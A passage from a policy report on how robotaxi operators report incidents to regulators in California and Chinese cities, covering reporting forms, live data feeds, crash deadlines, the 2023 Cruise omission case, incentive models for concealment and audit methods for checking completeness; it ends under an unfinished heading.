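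The public can see these filings, though not always in full. By September, the independent tracker Platform Aeronaut had collected filings up to the second quarter of 2026 and marked some as redacted or incomplete. The CPUC publishes no list of active cars, so the tracker estimates fleet sizes from the vehicle numbers in the filings.

### Police notices

Police notices are the only routine reports here that start outside the company. The officer confirms that the driving system was on and records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. The company must then send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car seemed dangerous.

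After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to an employee at the scene. The officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to find the notice and forward it. Without a traffic stop, the officer must send copies to both the company and the DMV. The Assembly's paper also notes that the notice carries no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. A human driver would pay a fine for the same offence and could eventually lose their licence.

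### One incident on every form

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 30 mph on a road with a 35 mph limit when it mistakes a plastic bag for a solid object. It brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in a little over two seconds. The car behind bumps it at walking pace, causing $600 of damage and no injuries. The robotaxi does not restart, and after 25 minutes an employee arrives and drives it away. A police officer leaves a notice for blocking traffic.

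| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Paid driverless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Yes, by the 30th of the next month | Yes, by the 30th of the next month | No |
| System failure | Only if the driver took over because of a malfunction | No | No |
| Immobilization | No; the safety driver can drive on | Yes, in the middle of the next month | Yes, at the end of the quarter |
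| Crash report to NHTSA and the DMV | No; damage under $1,000 | No; damage under $1,000 | No; damage under $1,000 |
| Police notice | Yes, if the officer still issues one | Yes, within 72 hours of receipt | Yes, within 72 hours of receipt |
| CPUC trip data | Only if carrying passengers under a CPUC permit | Only if carrying passengers under a CPUC permit | Yes, quarterly |

No form connects these entries. An official would have to match the braking event to the immobilization by vehicle number and time, and would find nothing about the bump in either entry.

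Small differences in a crash can change what the company must report. If the repair costs $1,100, the company must include the crash in its monthly reports to NHTSA and the DMV. A bumper with sensors could easily cost that much, so the company's estimate matters. If the passenger goes to hospital with a sore neck, the company has five days to report the crash.

Now suppose that a remote assistant gets the paid car moving after 25 minutes and no officer passes by. The company would have no immobilization, crash or notice to report, and the DMV would receive only the car's miles. For three years, the company must still keep the sensor data from the 30 seconds before the bump. The DMV can demand the data, but only if it learns of the bump.

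### What the public can see

Monthly reporting started on 26 August 2026. By the start of December, the DMV should have had monthly files for September, October and at least part of August, plus one set of quarterly reports. None of this data appears to be public yet. The reporting rules do not require the DMV to publish it, and a 2024 bill that would have required this, *CA AB3061*, did not become law.

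The change also left a gap in the record. The last disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025, and the DMV repealed the requirement before the next ones were due. Unless the DMV collected the data in some other way, no routine report covers safety drivers' takeovers from then until 26 August 2026, a period of nearly nine months. Some of the missing data may surface when companies apply to change their driverless testing permits, because they must then report a year of system failures.

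Anyone can request the new data under the state's public records law. The DMV has made this easier by prescribing a file name for each report, made up of the permit type, the kind of report and the month or quarter. An auditor can therefore request, for example, every immobilization file for October 2026. A missing file would itself be a finding, because companies must file even when they have nothing to report.

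## What operators must report in Chinese cities

Chinese cities require self-driving cars to send data to a government platform while they drive, whereas California's DMV waits for monthly or quarterly files. Companies also send crash reports and periodic reports to the city's joint working group, the committee of industry, transport and police departments that runs the pilot. Cities publish a small part of this information. An auditor should check each channel separately, because a stranded car can appear in the live feed without any official noticing it, and the working group can have a crash on file that the public hasn't heard about.

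### What the cars send while they drive

Suzhou's 2022 rules, Shenzhen's 2025 draft and Xiamen's 2026 draft all implement the 2021 national rules. They share a list of ten kinds of data, which very probably comes from the national text. A car must send the first four in real time:

- its identity, meaning the chassis number or temporary plate
- its control mode, meaning whether a person or the system is driving
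- its position
- its speed, acceleration and direction

The car records the other six kinds of data but doesn't have to send them live: what its sensors detected and how it responded, its lights and signals, all-round video of the street, video and sound from the cabin, any remote commands, and any faults. In Shenzhen and Xiamen, it must save all ten kinds for at least the 90 seconds before an accident or failure, and in Suzhou for at least 180 seconds. The company keeps the data for at least a year. None of the three cities sets a minimum recording time after an impact, although what a car does after hitting someone also matters.

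An official with these four signals could reconstruct much of what California collects on forms:

| California report | What the live signals show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Distance in self-driving mode, by car, road and hour | Little |
| System failures | Every switch from the system to a person | The reason for it |
| Immobilizations | Every long stop, with its place and length | Why the car stopped and who moved it |
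| Hard braking | Sudden drops in speed | What the car was reacting to, and the exact braking rate if it lasted less than a second |

Xiamen would require at least one transmission a second, which is enough for all of these except very short braking.

Shenzhen's feed would contain all of a 25-minute stop that California's routine reports can miss. However, a car that drives into a closed lane without detecting a problem sends the same signals as a car that is driving well. An official could find that mistake only by comparing the car's position with a map of the day's roadworks.

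Authorities also rely on the company for the feed. Under the ministries' 2023 pilot guide, a carmaker's platform collects the safety data, forwards it to the city or province, and must be able to resend anything that went missing. The guide also requires protection against tampering, and Longhua district's draft makes the operator responsible for the truth of what it uploads. Faking a continuous feed is harder than leaving an item out of a form, but to check the feed independently, an authority would have to compare it with something the company doesn't control, such as traffic cameras.

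The pilots in Beijing and Wuhan should fall under the same national minimum. Beijing's 2020 test rules assigned data collection and daily supervision to an authorised outside body. Both cities have since passed their own laws, and an auditor should get the current number of seconds and hours from each city's permit conditions.

### Crash reports and their deadlines

In every one of these cities a company has to call the police at once after a crash. The deadlines for telling the working group differ:

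| Rules | Death or serious injury | Other crashes | If the company reports late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzhou, 2022 | 24 hours | Monthly | The city can suspend its pilot for 24 months |
| Xiamen, 2026 draft | 24 hours | Monthly | The city can suspend its pilot for 24 months |
| Shenzhen, 2025 draft | Immediately | Immediately | No set penalty, but the city can suspend a company after any crash |
| Longhua district, 2026 draft | 12 hours | 48 hours | The district can suspend its pilot for 12 months |
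| National pilot guide, 2023 | Video within 2 hours, account within 24 | Video within 2 hours, report within 3 working days | It can be held liable for the crash |

The national guide doesn't set a floor for driverless robotaxis, because its pilots keep a safety officer in the driver's seat.

Suzhou, Xiamen and Longhua also apply the short deadline when a crash leaves a vehicle 损毁, a word that can mean wrecked or merely damaged. If it means damaged, operators must report almost every crash within 24 hours, or 12 in Longhua. An auditor should ask which reading the working group uses and whether it has told all the companies the same thing.

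Shenzhen's draft sets no deadline in hours, but it covers more than crashes. A company would have to stop, call the police and tell the working group whenever a car goes out of control or something similarly abnormal happens. The national guide requires a carmaker to immediately send an analysis of any event in which the driving system risked a collision. California requires no routine reports of near misses, except those that involve hard braking during testing.

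The guide also requires the carmaker and the operator to upload video after a crash, covering at least the 15 seconds before the impact and the 5 seconds after it, unless the system was switched on or off within that period. A party that withholds the required information, or delivers it late without good reason, bears responsibility for the accident, so losing the footage does not help a company in a dispute over fault.

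Suzhou instead relies on a long suspension. When a car is at fault in a crash that seriously injures someone, the city ends that car's permit. If the company also fails to report the crash within 24 hours, the city can suspend its whole pilot for 24 months. A fleet of 100 cars, each earning Shenzhen's record daily revenue per car, would lose about RMB 29 million ($4 million) in revenue over those 24 months. Hiding a serious crash therefore makes no financial sense, especially as the police will usually know of it. Companies have less incentive to report a minor scrape that nobody called in, because the 24-month suspension doesn't apply.

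After the police determine fault, the company must send the working group a full analysis, within two working days in Suzhou and five in Xiamen and Longhua. On Suzhou's form, the company reports whether the car was driving itself, who was hurt, what was damaged and why the crash happened, and includes photographs. The form records the car's colour but not its software version, so an official could not tell from the forms alone whether similar crashes involved the same release.

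### Periodic reports

Suzhou, Shenzhen and Xiamen require a report every six months and a final report within a month after road testing or demonstration application ends. Suzhou and Shenzhen don't specify what the six-monthly report must contain.

Longhua's draft includes a template for companies to fill in every quarter. For each car, the company reports the hours driven, average speed, distance under self-driving and human control, number of takeovers and average distance between takeovers. It lists the "main" situations and places in which drivers took over, analyses the causes, and explains what it will change. It also describes any crashes and reports its fleet size and number of orders.

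This is close to the disengagement report that California has just abolished. It improves on that report by requiring the company to connect the takeovers to a plan for fixing their causes. But it describes only the main situations, so a rare and dangerous one can be hidden in the total. If a car needed help 40 times at ordinary junctions and once beside a school bus, the report would list 41 takeovers, mainly at junctions. The draft would let the district see each takeover by checking the live feed, but not the reason for it.

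Longhua requires companies to submit the report in the last ten working days of each quarter. Companies fill in the start and end dates of the reporting period themselves, so an auditor should check that each period begins the day after the previous one ended.

### What can cost a company its permit

Shanghai's rules have the clearest list of reporting failures. Under a 2026 draft by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, officials can call in a company and order it to correct the problem if it fails to connect its data to the city platform, doesn't transmit and keep fault information, or reports a crash late. They suspend the company only if it refuses or the correction isn't good enough. If the company deliberately conceals a crash or submits false data, the city has to end its pilot.

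Under the same list, a company would have lost its pilot if it let its testing stall without good reason. The city presumably wanted to stop companies from collecting permits they don't use. But a company that keeps its cars off the road for three months to look for a fault would have to convince officials that this was a good reason, which would mean telling them about the fault. A city that wants cautious operators should add that a safety pause always counts as a good reason.

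The final Shanghai measures took effect on 30 October 2026, according to the legal tracker *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Its compiler used language models to build it and advises readers to check the official texts. The measures require immediate suspension and reporting after certain serious crashes or events. When a driverless car is stuck, the company must send staff within 15 minutes. The draft distinguished between late and concealed reports, and an auditor should confirm that the final measures do too.

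Under the national guide, traffic police can refer a car to the city's regulators once its driving system has caused three violations that each carry at least three penalty points, or two crashes in which it was at least equally to blame. A carmaker must leave the pilot if its system is mainly responsible for a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three, or if the carmaker conceals information or submits false material. Operators that don't connect their cars to the local platform or don't supply crash information lose their place in the pilot until they correct the problem.

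Longhua could end a permit if the company seriously obstructs traffic or causes a major public controversy and refuses to fix the problem. Requiring a refusal makes this rule safer than Beijing E-Town's, under which a company can lose its mileage payment for bad publicity alone.

In some respects, Chinese officials depend less on companies for information than California's do. Shenzhen's draft has the traffic police regularly send the violations they record to the working group, and the national guide has them send copies to the local platform. In California, the company itself forwards the officer's notice to the DMV after a traffic stop.

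### The national safety standard

The industry ministry's draft mandatory standard for driving systems, on which comments closed on 13 April 2026, would add a requirement that manufacturers keep monitoring their systems after release. According to Sidley, manufacturers would need a safety management system covering design, production and oversight of vehicles on the road, and every car would need a recorder for automated-driving data. Inspectors could examine the company's processes and its safety case, which would have to cover hazards, testing and the evidence for each claim. The draft would also require monitoring of communications with remote assistants.

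Sidley's lawyers, working from a machine translation, found the proposal largely qualitative, with words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" left undefined. The proposal had more detailed requirements for Level 3 cars than for driverless ones. The lawyers' summary mentions no deadline for reporting a crash to a city, so the city rules above would still set that deadline.

The authorities issued the final version of the mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It will replace a voluntary 2024 standard in July 2027. The text covers safety assurance and remote assistance, according to TechNode. Carmakers must have safety systems in place before deployment, as Cheng reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

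It is less clear how far the standard will apply to pilot cars on temporary plates. Suzhou, Shenzhen and Xiamen require test cars to pass the mandatory checks for their vehicle type, apart from durability, but exempt them from individual checks they can't pass because they are self-driving. A company could try to use that exemption to avoid a standard written for self-driving systems. The cities could prevent this by naming GB 44721-2026 in their permits.

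*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in August 2026 four national agencies began a one-year enforcement campaign that includes checks on whether companies have kept complete logs for investigations.

### What the public gets to see

Suzhou, Shenzhen and Xiamen must publish safety notices, where and when companies are testing, and what they are testing. None of the three has to publish crashes, takeovers or the distance each company has driven.

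Beijing published distances for its first year of testing. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试2018年度工作报告* lists 56 licensed cars from eight companies and the kilometres each company drove, 153,565 in all. Baidu's 45 cars drove 91% of that distance. The report describes the driving as safe but gives no figures for crashes or takeovers.

A government-affiliated research centre published a second report for the same year, based on monitors installed in the cars. It described 23 situations that required a person to take over, such as other cars cutting into the lane or driving the wrong way, according to Quartz's *Want to know how well China's autonomous cars are driving?*. It did not name the companies or state how often takeovers happened. Quartz had to use California's data instead, in which Baidu's cars had one disengagement every 331 km in 2018 and Pony.ai's one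 every 1,645 km. At those rates, Baidu would have had more than 400 disengagements in Beijing, and Pony.ai about six. Beijing's roads differ from California's, so the real numbers may have been quite different, but the monitors had probably recorded them.

Later official publications from Chinese cities mostly report growth. Beijing's explanatory note to its 2024 draft law reports 31 licensed companies and more than 28 million km of testing, but does not break down the distance by company. Hubei Daily reported in April 2024 that Wuhan had nearly 570 self-driving taxis and buses and had served almost 1.2 million orders in a year. Wuhan's test zone also issued a yearly report for 2022 that covered vehicle supervision, according to China Services Info's *Wuhan ICV test zone issues annual report* (2023). Shanghai still publishes a yearly report, and the 2025 edition, *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）*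 (2026), opens by praising the city's pioneering spirit and its lead over the rest of the country. It is unclear whether Beijing has kept up its road-test reports.

Crashes usually become public because somebody saw them. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, which is based on press reports, shows what the public learned about two of them:

- **Wuhan, 7 July 2024:** A Baidu robotaxi pulled away on a green light and hit a pedestrian who was reportedly crossing on red. The pedestrian had minor injuries, and Baidu was said to be cooperating with the authorities.
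- **Zhuzhou, 6 December 2025:** A robotaxi run by Hellobike hit two people near a pedestrian crossing, and one was trapped under the car until police and bystanders lifted it. The authorities suspended the service. The police collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests, and the service stayed suspended.

The page has no entry for a crash reported in Chongqing in 2025, so an auditor would have to ask the city's working group for its record.

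The database lists no published technical finding for either case. The Wuhan account depends on the colour of a traffic light, which the car's stored video would probably show. The Zhuzhou test results would also matter in other cities, because the database lists Baidu among the developers involved. If the cars use Baidu's driving software, cars in other cities may have the same fault.

People hurt in a crash now have a better chance of obtaining the data through the courts. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets judges order a manufacturer, seller or operator to hand over true and complete driving records when the court needs them to find the cause. A draft revision of the road traffic law has a chapter on self-driving cars, and the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety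 Law Reform* (2026) links the revision to the March fleet outage in Wuhan. Neither the guidance nor the draft gives researchers or journalists access to any data.

### Whether live data beats self-reporting

With a live feed, unlike a form, the company doesn't decide whether a stop was long enough to report or whether a mistake was a malfunction. The city gets the data before anyone has had time to consider how they will look, and every operator sends them in the same format. A feed is much better than California's quarterly files if a city wants to know how many cars blocked a road last night.

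The difficulty is that someone has to review the data. If 1,000 cars each drive 16 hours a day and report once a second, the platform receives 57.6 million readings a day. Software can pick out the long stops. If each car made one unexplained stop a week, people would have to check about 140 a day, which at ten minutes each would take three full-time staff. A city could afford that, but the rules described here set deadlines almost entirely for the companies, and none specifies how quickly officials must review the feed.

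Several cities pass monitoring work to outside bodies. Longhua could hire one to analyse the driving data and report regularly to the working group. In Suzhou, the body that monitors the cars also runs the simulation tests that companies must pass, and charges published prices for them. In Xiamen, the product-testing institute that collects the data can also be the laboratory that tests the cars. A body that earns fees from operators has a reason to keep them as customers, though it may also understand their cars better than a transport official.

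A city's interest in promoting the industry is harder to correct than a shortage of staff. Beijing's 2024 draft law put the growth of the self-driving industry into the city's annual plan, called for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, and had the industry department lead the joint body that carries it out. An official there can see a problem in the live data and decide it isn't worth raising. Zhuzhou did suspend its operator, but after a crash in front of witnesses. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese city restricting an operator because of something officials found in the live data. Officials may rarely act on the data, or they may do so privately, and outsiders can't tell which.

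California's forms contain less information than the Chinese data feeds, arrive later and leave more to the company's judgement. But anyone can request them, so a journalist or a rival can notice what an official missed or chose to ignore. A Chinese city could gain much of that benefit by using its feed to calculate each operator's monthly distance, takeovers and stops of more than five minutes, and publishing the totals on its website. It would not have to publish any video or sensor data. Beijing's monitors were already collecting data on takeovers in 2018, when the city had 56 cars to monitor.

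## Checking whether the reports are complete

California's forms and the Chinese live feeds both leave a company some control over what officials learn. Financial incentives affect how the company uses that control, so an auditor can begin by estimating when reporting honestly costs it less than not reporting.

### When reporting costs less than silence

Suppose a robotaxi has an incident that no official knows about. If the company reports it, it bears a cost *D*, made up of delay, lost growth and any public support that depends on growth. If it keeps quiet and officials find out, it bears *D* anyway, plus a penalty *F* for hiding the incident. If they never find out, it pays nothing. With a probability *p* of discovery, silence costs *p* × (*D* + *F*) on average, so reporting is the cheaper choice when

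*p* ≥ *D* / (*D* + *F*)

In these examples, the amounts are in millions of yuan and the penalty of 10 is an assumption:

| Case | *D* | *F* | Lowest *p* at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incident | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 90-day suspension of 1,000 cars earning Shenzhen's record fares | 35 | 10 | 78% |
| The same suspension, plus the loss of Beijing E-Town's maximum mileage payment | 38 | 10 | 79% |
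| The same suspension, plus the loss of Guangzhou's maximum reward for 1,000 cars | 85 | 10 | 89% |
| 90-day suspension of 100 cars in Suzhou, where hiding a serious crash can bring a 24-month suspension | 3.5 | 29 | 11% |

Scale-linked support raises *D*. Guangzhou's reward could make silence the cheaper choice even if officials discovered five hidden incidents out of six.

A city can also use *p* to calculate the penalty it needs, which is *D* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. If officials would discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for a company with RMB 35 million at stake needs to be RMB 140 million. If they would discover one in two, RMB 35 million is enough. An authority that can't impose large fines can therefore compensate by checking more.

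The model leaves out reputation, criminal liability and the need to deal with the same regulator for years, all of which make discovery worse for the company than the fine alone. It ignores that employees with a conscience may talk, which raises *p*, and that discovery may come only after the company has expanded or raised money, which makes silence more attractive. It also assumes that somebody at the company weighs the options and decides to hide the incident, but there is no sign that anybody did so in the best-documented case.

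### What Cruise told officials

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph. Cruise (2024) commissioned an inquiry into its response from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed it with the CPUC. The firm reconstructed the response from more than 205,000 documents and 88 interviews.

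A contractor photographed a trail of blood at the scene that night. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues on an internal channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. Managers discussed this at two early meetings, and more than 100 employees knew before the company first briefed officials at 10:05 a.m. The dragging was "the biggest issue", according to notes from a preparatory meeting. The staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions, but not to raise it themselves.

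| Audience | What they got on 3 October | What they got later |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A call in which the video stopped at the impact; the full video at 1:40 p.m.; a written report at 2:37 p.m. that omitted the dragging | A ten-day report that omitted it again; a corrected report on 3 November |
| DMV | A video that, according to most of the Cruise staff present, was the full one, and according to the DMV ended at the first stop | The full video on 13 October |
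| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | The full video on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned the attempt to pull over but not the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, played several times, after which officials asked about the second movement | |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her | |

The California DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, according to its suspension order (2023). A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first federal report. He filed the second, which stated that there were no updates, without a lawyer reviewing it.

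Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a preoccupation with news stories that wrongly held Cruise responsible for the first collision. It found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators, though some interviewees described a colleague's relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. But the firm did not interview the regulators, and its clients in the inquiry included Cruise's owner, General Motors (GM). Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

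Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The admission is stronger evidence about the federal report than the company's own inquiry, although a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial.

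Cruise's growth was at stake. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) had let Cruise expand its driverless service in August 2023. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's office on the morning after the crash to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. Two weeks later, a DMV official told Cruise that the department wanted to settle the incident before returning to the expansion plan. No California authority is known to have paid Cruise per car or per mile, so a company can leave out the worst part of a crash without receiving an operating subsidy. But none of the documents shows that the expansion caused the omission.

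### What the omission cost

On 24 October 2023, the day GM reported its quarterly earnings, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave four grounds, including that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 driving systems and cut 24% of its staff.

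The fines were small by comparison:

- **CPUC:** $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days without a full account. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked it to explain why it should not pay more. SFist (2024) reported that the state rejected calls for an independent investigation.
- **NHTSA:** $1.5 million, under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.
- **Federal prosecutors:** $500,000, with a three-year agreement under which they can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

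The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. For a company that would lose $5 million by reporting (roughly the RMB 35 million in the model), fines of that size make reporting cheaper than concealment only if the chance of discovery is at least 70%. In 2015, GM agreed to forfeit $900 million in a case that included a charge of concealing facts from NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. With a penalty that large, a 1% chance of discovery would be enough to make reporting cheaper.

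Cruise's main loss was its business. It never resumed paid driverless rides, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. Cruise's omission can't explain all of that, because the DMV also based its order on the car's behaviour.

NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also provides a useful list of information to request. For two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its cars and miles by postcode, whether a safety driver was on board, and its main software updates. It had to report both the traffic violations it observed and those police had cited it for. When Cruise reviewed its older federal reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details about minor crashes.

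### Evidence from workplaces

Some employers reward staff or managers for having few recorded injuries, which is similar to rewarding an operator for a clean record. Pransky and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed and interviewed workers doing similar jobs at several industrial sites. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the previous year, although about 30% had lost working time or needed restricted duties because of one. Managers at these sites aimed for zero reported injuries, and some workers feared reprisals.

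*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with medical claims from the same site. Contractors with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries they should have logged, and those with a good one left out 47%.

These studies show that official counts can miss most injuries, but they do not isolate the effect of a reward. The US Government Accountability Office looked for research on that effect in 2012 and found little. Insurance priced on past claims creates a similar incentive. A driver may pay for a $600 scratch rather than lose a discount worth $250 a year for three years. Robotaxi companies are less able to hide incidents than these drivers or contractors because their cars record almost everything, but they gain more from a clean record than a contractor gains from a bonus.

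### What goes missing without a false statement

A company can file everything the law requires and still give the public very little information about its crashes. For most of a year, Tesla was the only self-driving car operator that had NHTSA withhold the whole written account of every crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Once Tesla released the accounts in 2026, they mostly pointed to causes other than the driving system. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that in at least two of the crashes a remote employee had been driving the car, a fact missing from the redacted reports. NHTSA had the full text throughout, but the redactions hampered people who might check its work, such as journalists, researchers and city officials.

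Courts have largely accepted the companies' argument. The Drive reported that when The Washington Post sued for NHTSA's Tesla crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well its technology works. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that crash narratives and software versions can stay confidential. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge was not persuaded that disclosing the conditions in which a system is meant to work would do harm. In another case, *Greenspan v. DOT* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), the court noted that NHTSA had promised Tesla confidentiality when it collected the data. An authority that wants to publish certain data should therefore say so before requesting it.

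Public copies of permit files can also be incomplete. In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret after someone requested the file, and a Sacramento court sided with the company. The disputed parts included how Waymo's cars handle emergencies, information that fire departments would want.

Narrow definitions can keep an event out of the reports. Some Cruise employees read the federal form as covering only the collision, although it asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise also filed no narrative report on the crash with the DMV, because the state form applied only to cars on a testing permit. California has since closed that gap, but its new definitions of "system failure" and "immobilization" leave others.

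Even an unredacted narrative may omit important details. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read the narratives in NHTSA's crash files from 2021 to 2026 and compared them with the boxes companies had ticked. Where the boxes recorded an airbag going off, at least 18% of the narratives did not mention it, and where the boxes named a police agency, at least 46% did not mention the police. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model drew that conclusion from only seven of the narratives. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording, though the model probably made some mistakes too.

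### Checks an auditor can run

The easiest check is to compare a report with the company's own video. NHTSA discovered Cruise's omission by watching footage it had requested and received about an hour before the faulty report. An auditor could draw ten serious incidents at random, watch the footage through to the moment when someone moved the car, and note anything missing from the written account. Comparing everything the company told different agencies also helps. In the Cruise case, three city departments had seen on the first afternoon what the DMV found out later.

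The auditor also needs a list of incidents from outside the company, such as from the police, emergency dispatchers or an insurer, because video can't reveal an incident that the company never mentioned. Insurance claims are particularly useful because the other driver files them and wants to be paid. The auditor should match the list to the company's reports by number plate, time and place, since a police officer may not record that a car was driving itself.

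Suppose the company reported 60 crashes and the police recorded 40, and 30 crashes appear on both lists. The company reported 75% of the crashes that the police knew about. If it was equally thorough with the rest, the true total is 80, and 20 crashes are missing from its reports. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that a crash on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Serious crashes tend to appear on both, so the true gap is usually larger than the estimate.

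Police records are also incomplete. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites earlier work in which 45% of road casualties admitted to Scottish hospitals were missing from police files. In Hong Kong, police files included only about a third of the children and cyclists who needed hospital care. An auditor concerned about cyclists should also ask for ambulance or hospital data. Minor crashes are even harder to trace. According to *SAVeD* (2025), more than two-thirds of them go unreported, which is one reason it compiles social-media videos of crashes and near misses.

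Social media can reveal individual incidents that companies did not report. When NHTSA opened its investigation into Cruise in October 2023, it listed four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. Cruise may not have had to report those two, but an auditor would want to know why they were missing from its reports. Videos and press stories are much less useful for estimating totals. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared press-reported incidents with the collisions that companies reported to the California DMV from 2019 to early 2025. The press reported at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated, so an auditor can infer almost nothing from a month with few press reports.

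Emergency dispatch logs are probably the best outside record of stranded cars, as the 31 calls to Waymo during San Francisco's power outage suggest. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collected such stops from public sources and found that companies and agencies report them in separate and inconsistent systems. In a Chinese city, the auditor can also check each long stop and sudden loss of speed in the live feed against calls to the traffic police and the company's crash reports.

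Another check compares minor crashes with serious ones, because a company can leave out a scrape more easily than a crash that sent someone to hospital. In Jang's data, 319 of 2,450 crashes (13%) involved a clear injury or an airbag, so companies reported almost seven lesser crashes for each serious one. At that ratio, a company with 10 serious crashes would be expected to report 67 or so lesser ones, and reporting only 20 would be far below that. Faster roads or a higher reporting threshold could explain the gap, and the auditor should rule those out before suspecting the company of leaving out crashes.

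The auditor has to clean the data before calculating any ratio. The 3,773 filings in Jang's files covered 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads, because companies file updates and several companies can report the same crash. Towing is a poor sign of severity, since operators tow cars that can't restart on their own. Operators also fill in the same box differently. For a car with nobody on board, Waymo entered "none" as the driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021 to 2024 data for "none" finds 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's.

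Finally, the auditor should look at the weeks before a permit decision, when a company has the most to lose from a bad report. Suppose a company normally reports 12 minor events a week but reports only 16 in total over the four weeks before the decision, when 48 would be expected. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, but the company may have driven less, chosen easier streets or used its best safety drivers. The auditor should therefore also compare the distance and routes, and then count the hard stops in the cars' logs for those weeks.

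The auditor should count events by the date they happened, not the date they were reported, and repeat the count a few months later. In 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported crashes several months or more after they happened, when the rules generally allowed one to five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025). Whatever the reason, a late report can't influence a permit that an official has already signed. If late reports fill a gap only after the company has its permit, the auditor should ask when the company first learned of each event.

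## Judging what pilot data can reveal before a fleet grows

Even if a company reports every incident, a small fleet may not have driven far enough for a clean record to be good evidence of safety. Some faults don't depend on distance, because they lie in the servers, networks and control rooms that every car shares. An authority deciding whether a fleet may grow therefore has to know how many miles the record covers and whether miles are the right measure for the fault it is worried about.

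### The rule of three

If a company has driven *n* miles without a crash, its true crash rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, with 95% confidence. If crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. A company with a crash rate above about 3/*n* would therefore have a clean record less than 5% of the time.

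The 50,000 crash-free miles that California could see before driverless testing cannot rule out a crash rate as high as one every 16,700 miles. A company needs 1.5 million crash-free miles to show a rate below one crash every 500,000 miles. Shenzhen's draft would let a company add driverless cars after 1,000 crash-free km, which rule out only rates worse than one crash every 333 km.

Deaths are so rare that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show that it was no worse than the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

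The distance driven before a crash still counts as evidence. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one crash and 6.3 after two. A company that crashes after driving 29,000 of the 30,000 km Shenzhen would require before driverless testing needs about 47,000 km in total to support the same claim about its crash rate, so it has to drive about 18,000 km more. An authority that restarted the count would require another 30,000 km.

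The rule assumes that the company would have reported a crash. In the study of construction contractors, even those with a good safety climate left 47% of injuries out of their logs. If an operator left out the same share of its crashes, 50,000 miles with no reported crashes would rule out only a rate worse than one crash every 8,800 miles.

Pooling a pilot's miles also assumes that the system stayed the same. If a company drives 1.5 million miles, split equally among ten software releases, the current release has driven only 150,000 of them. The older miles are still useful evidence, since most of the code carries over, but how useful depends on what changed.

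### What the largest safety comparisons show

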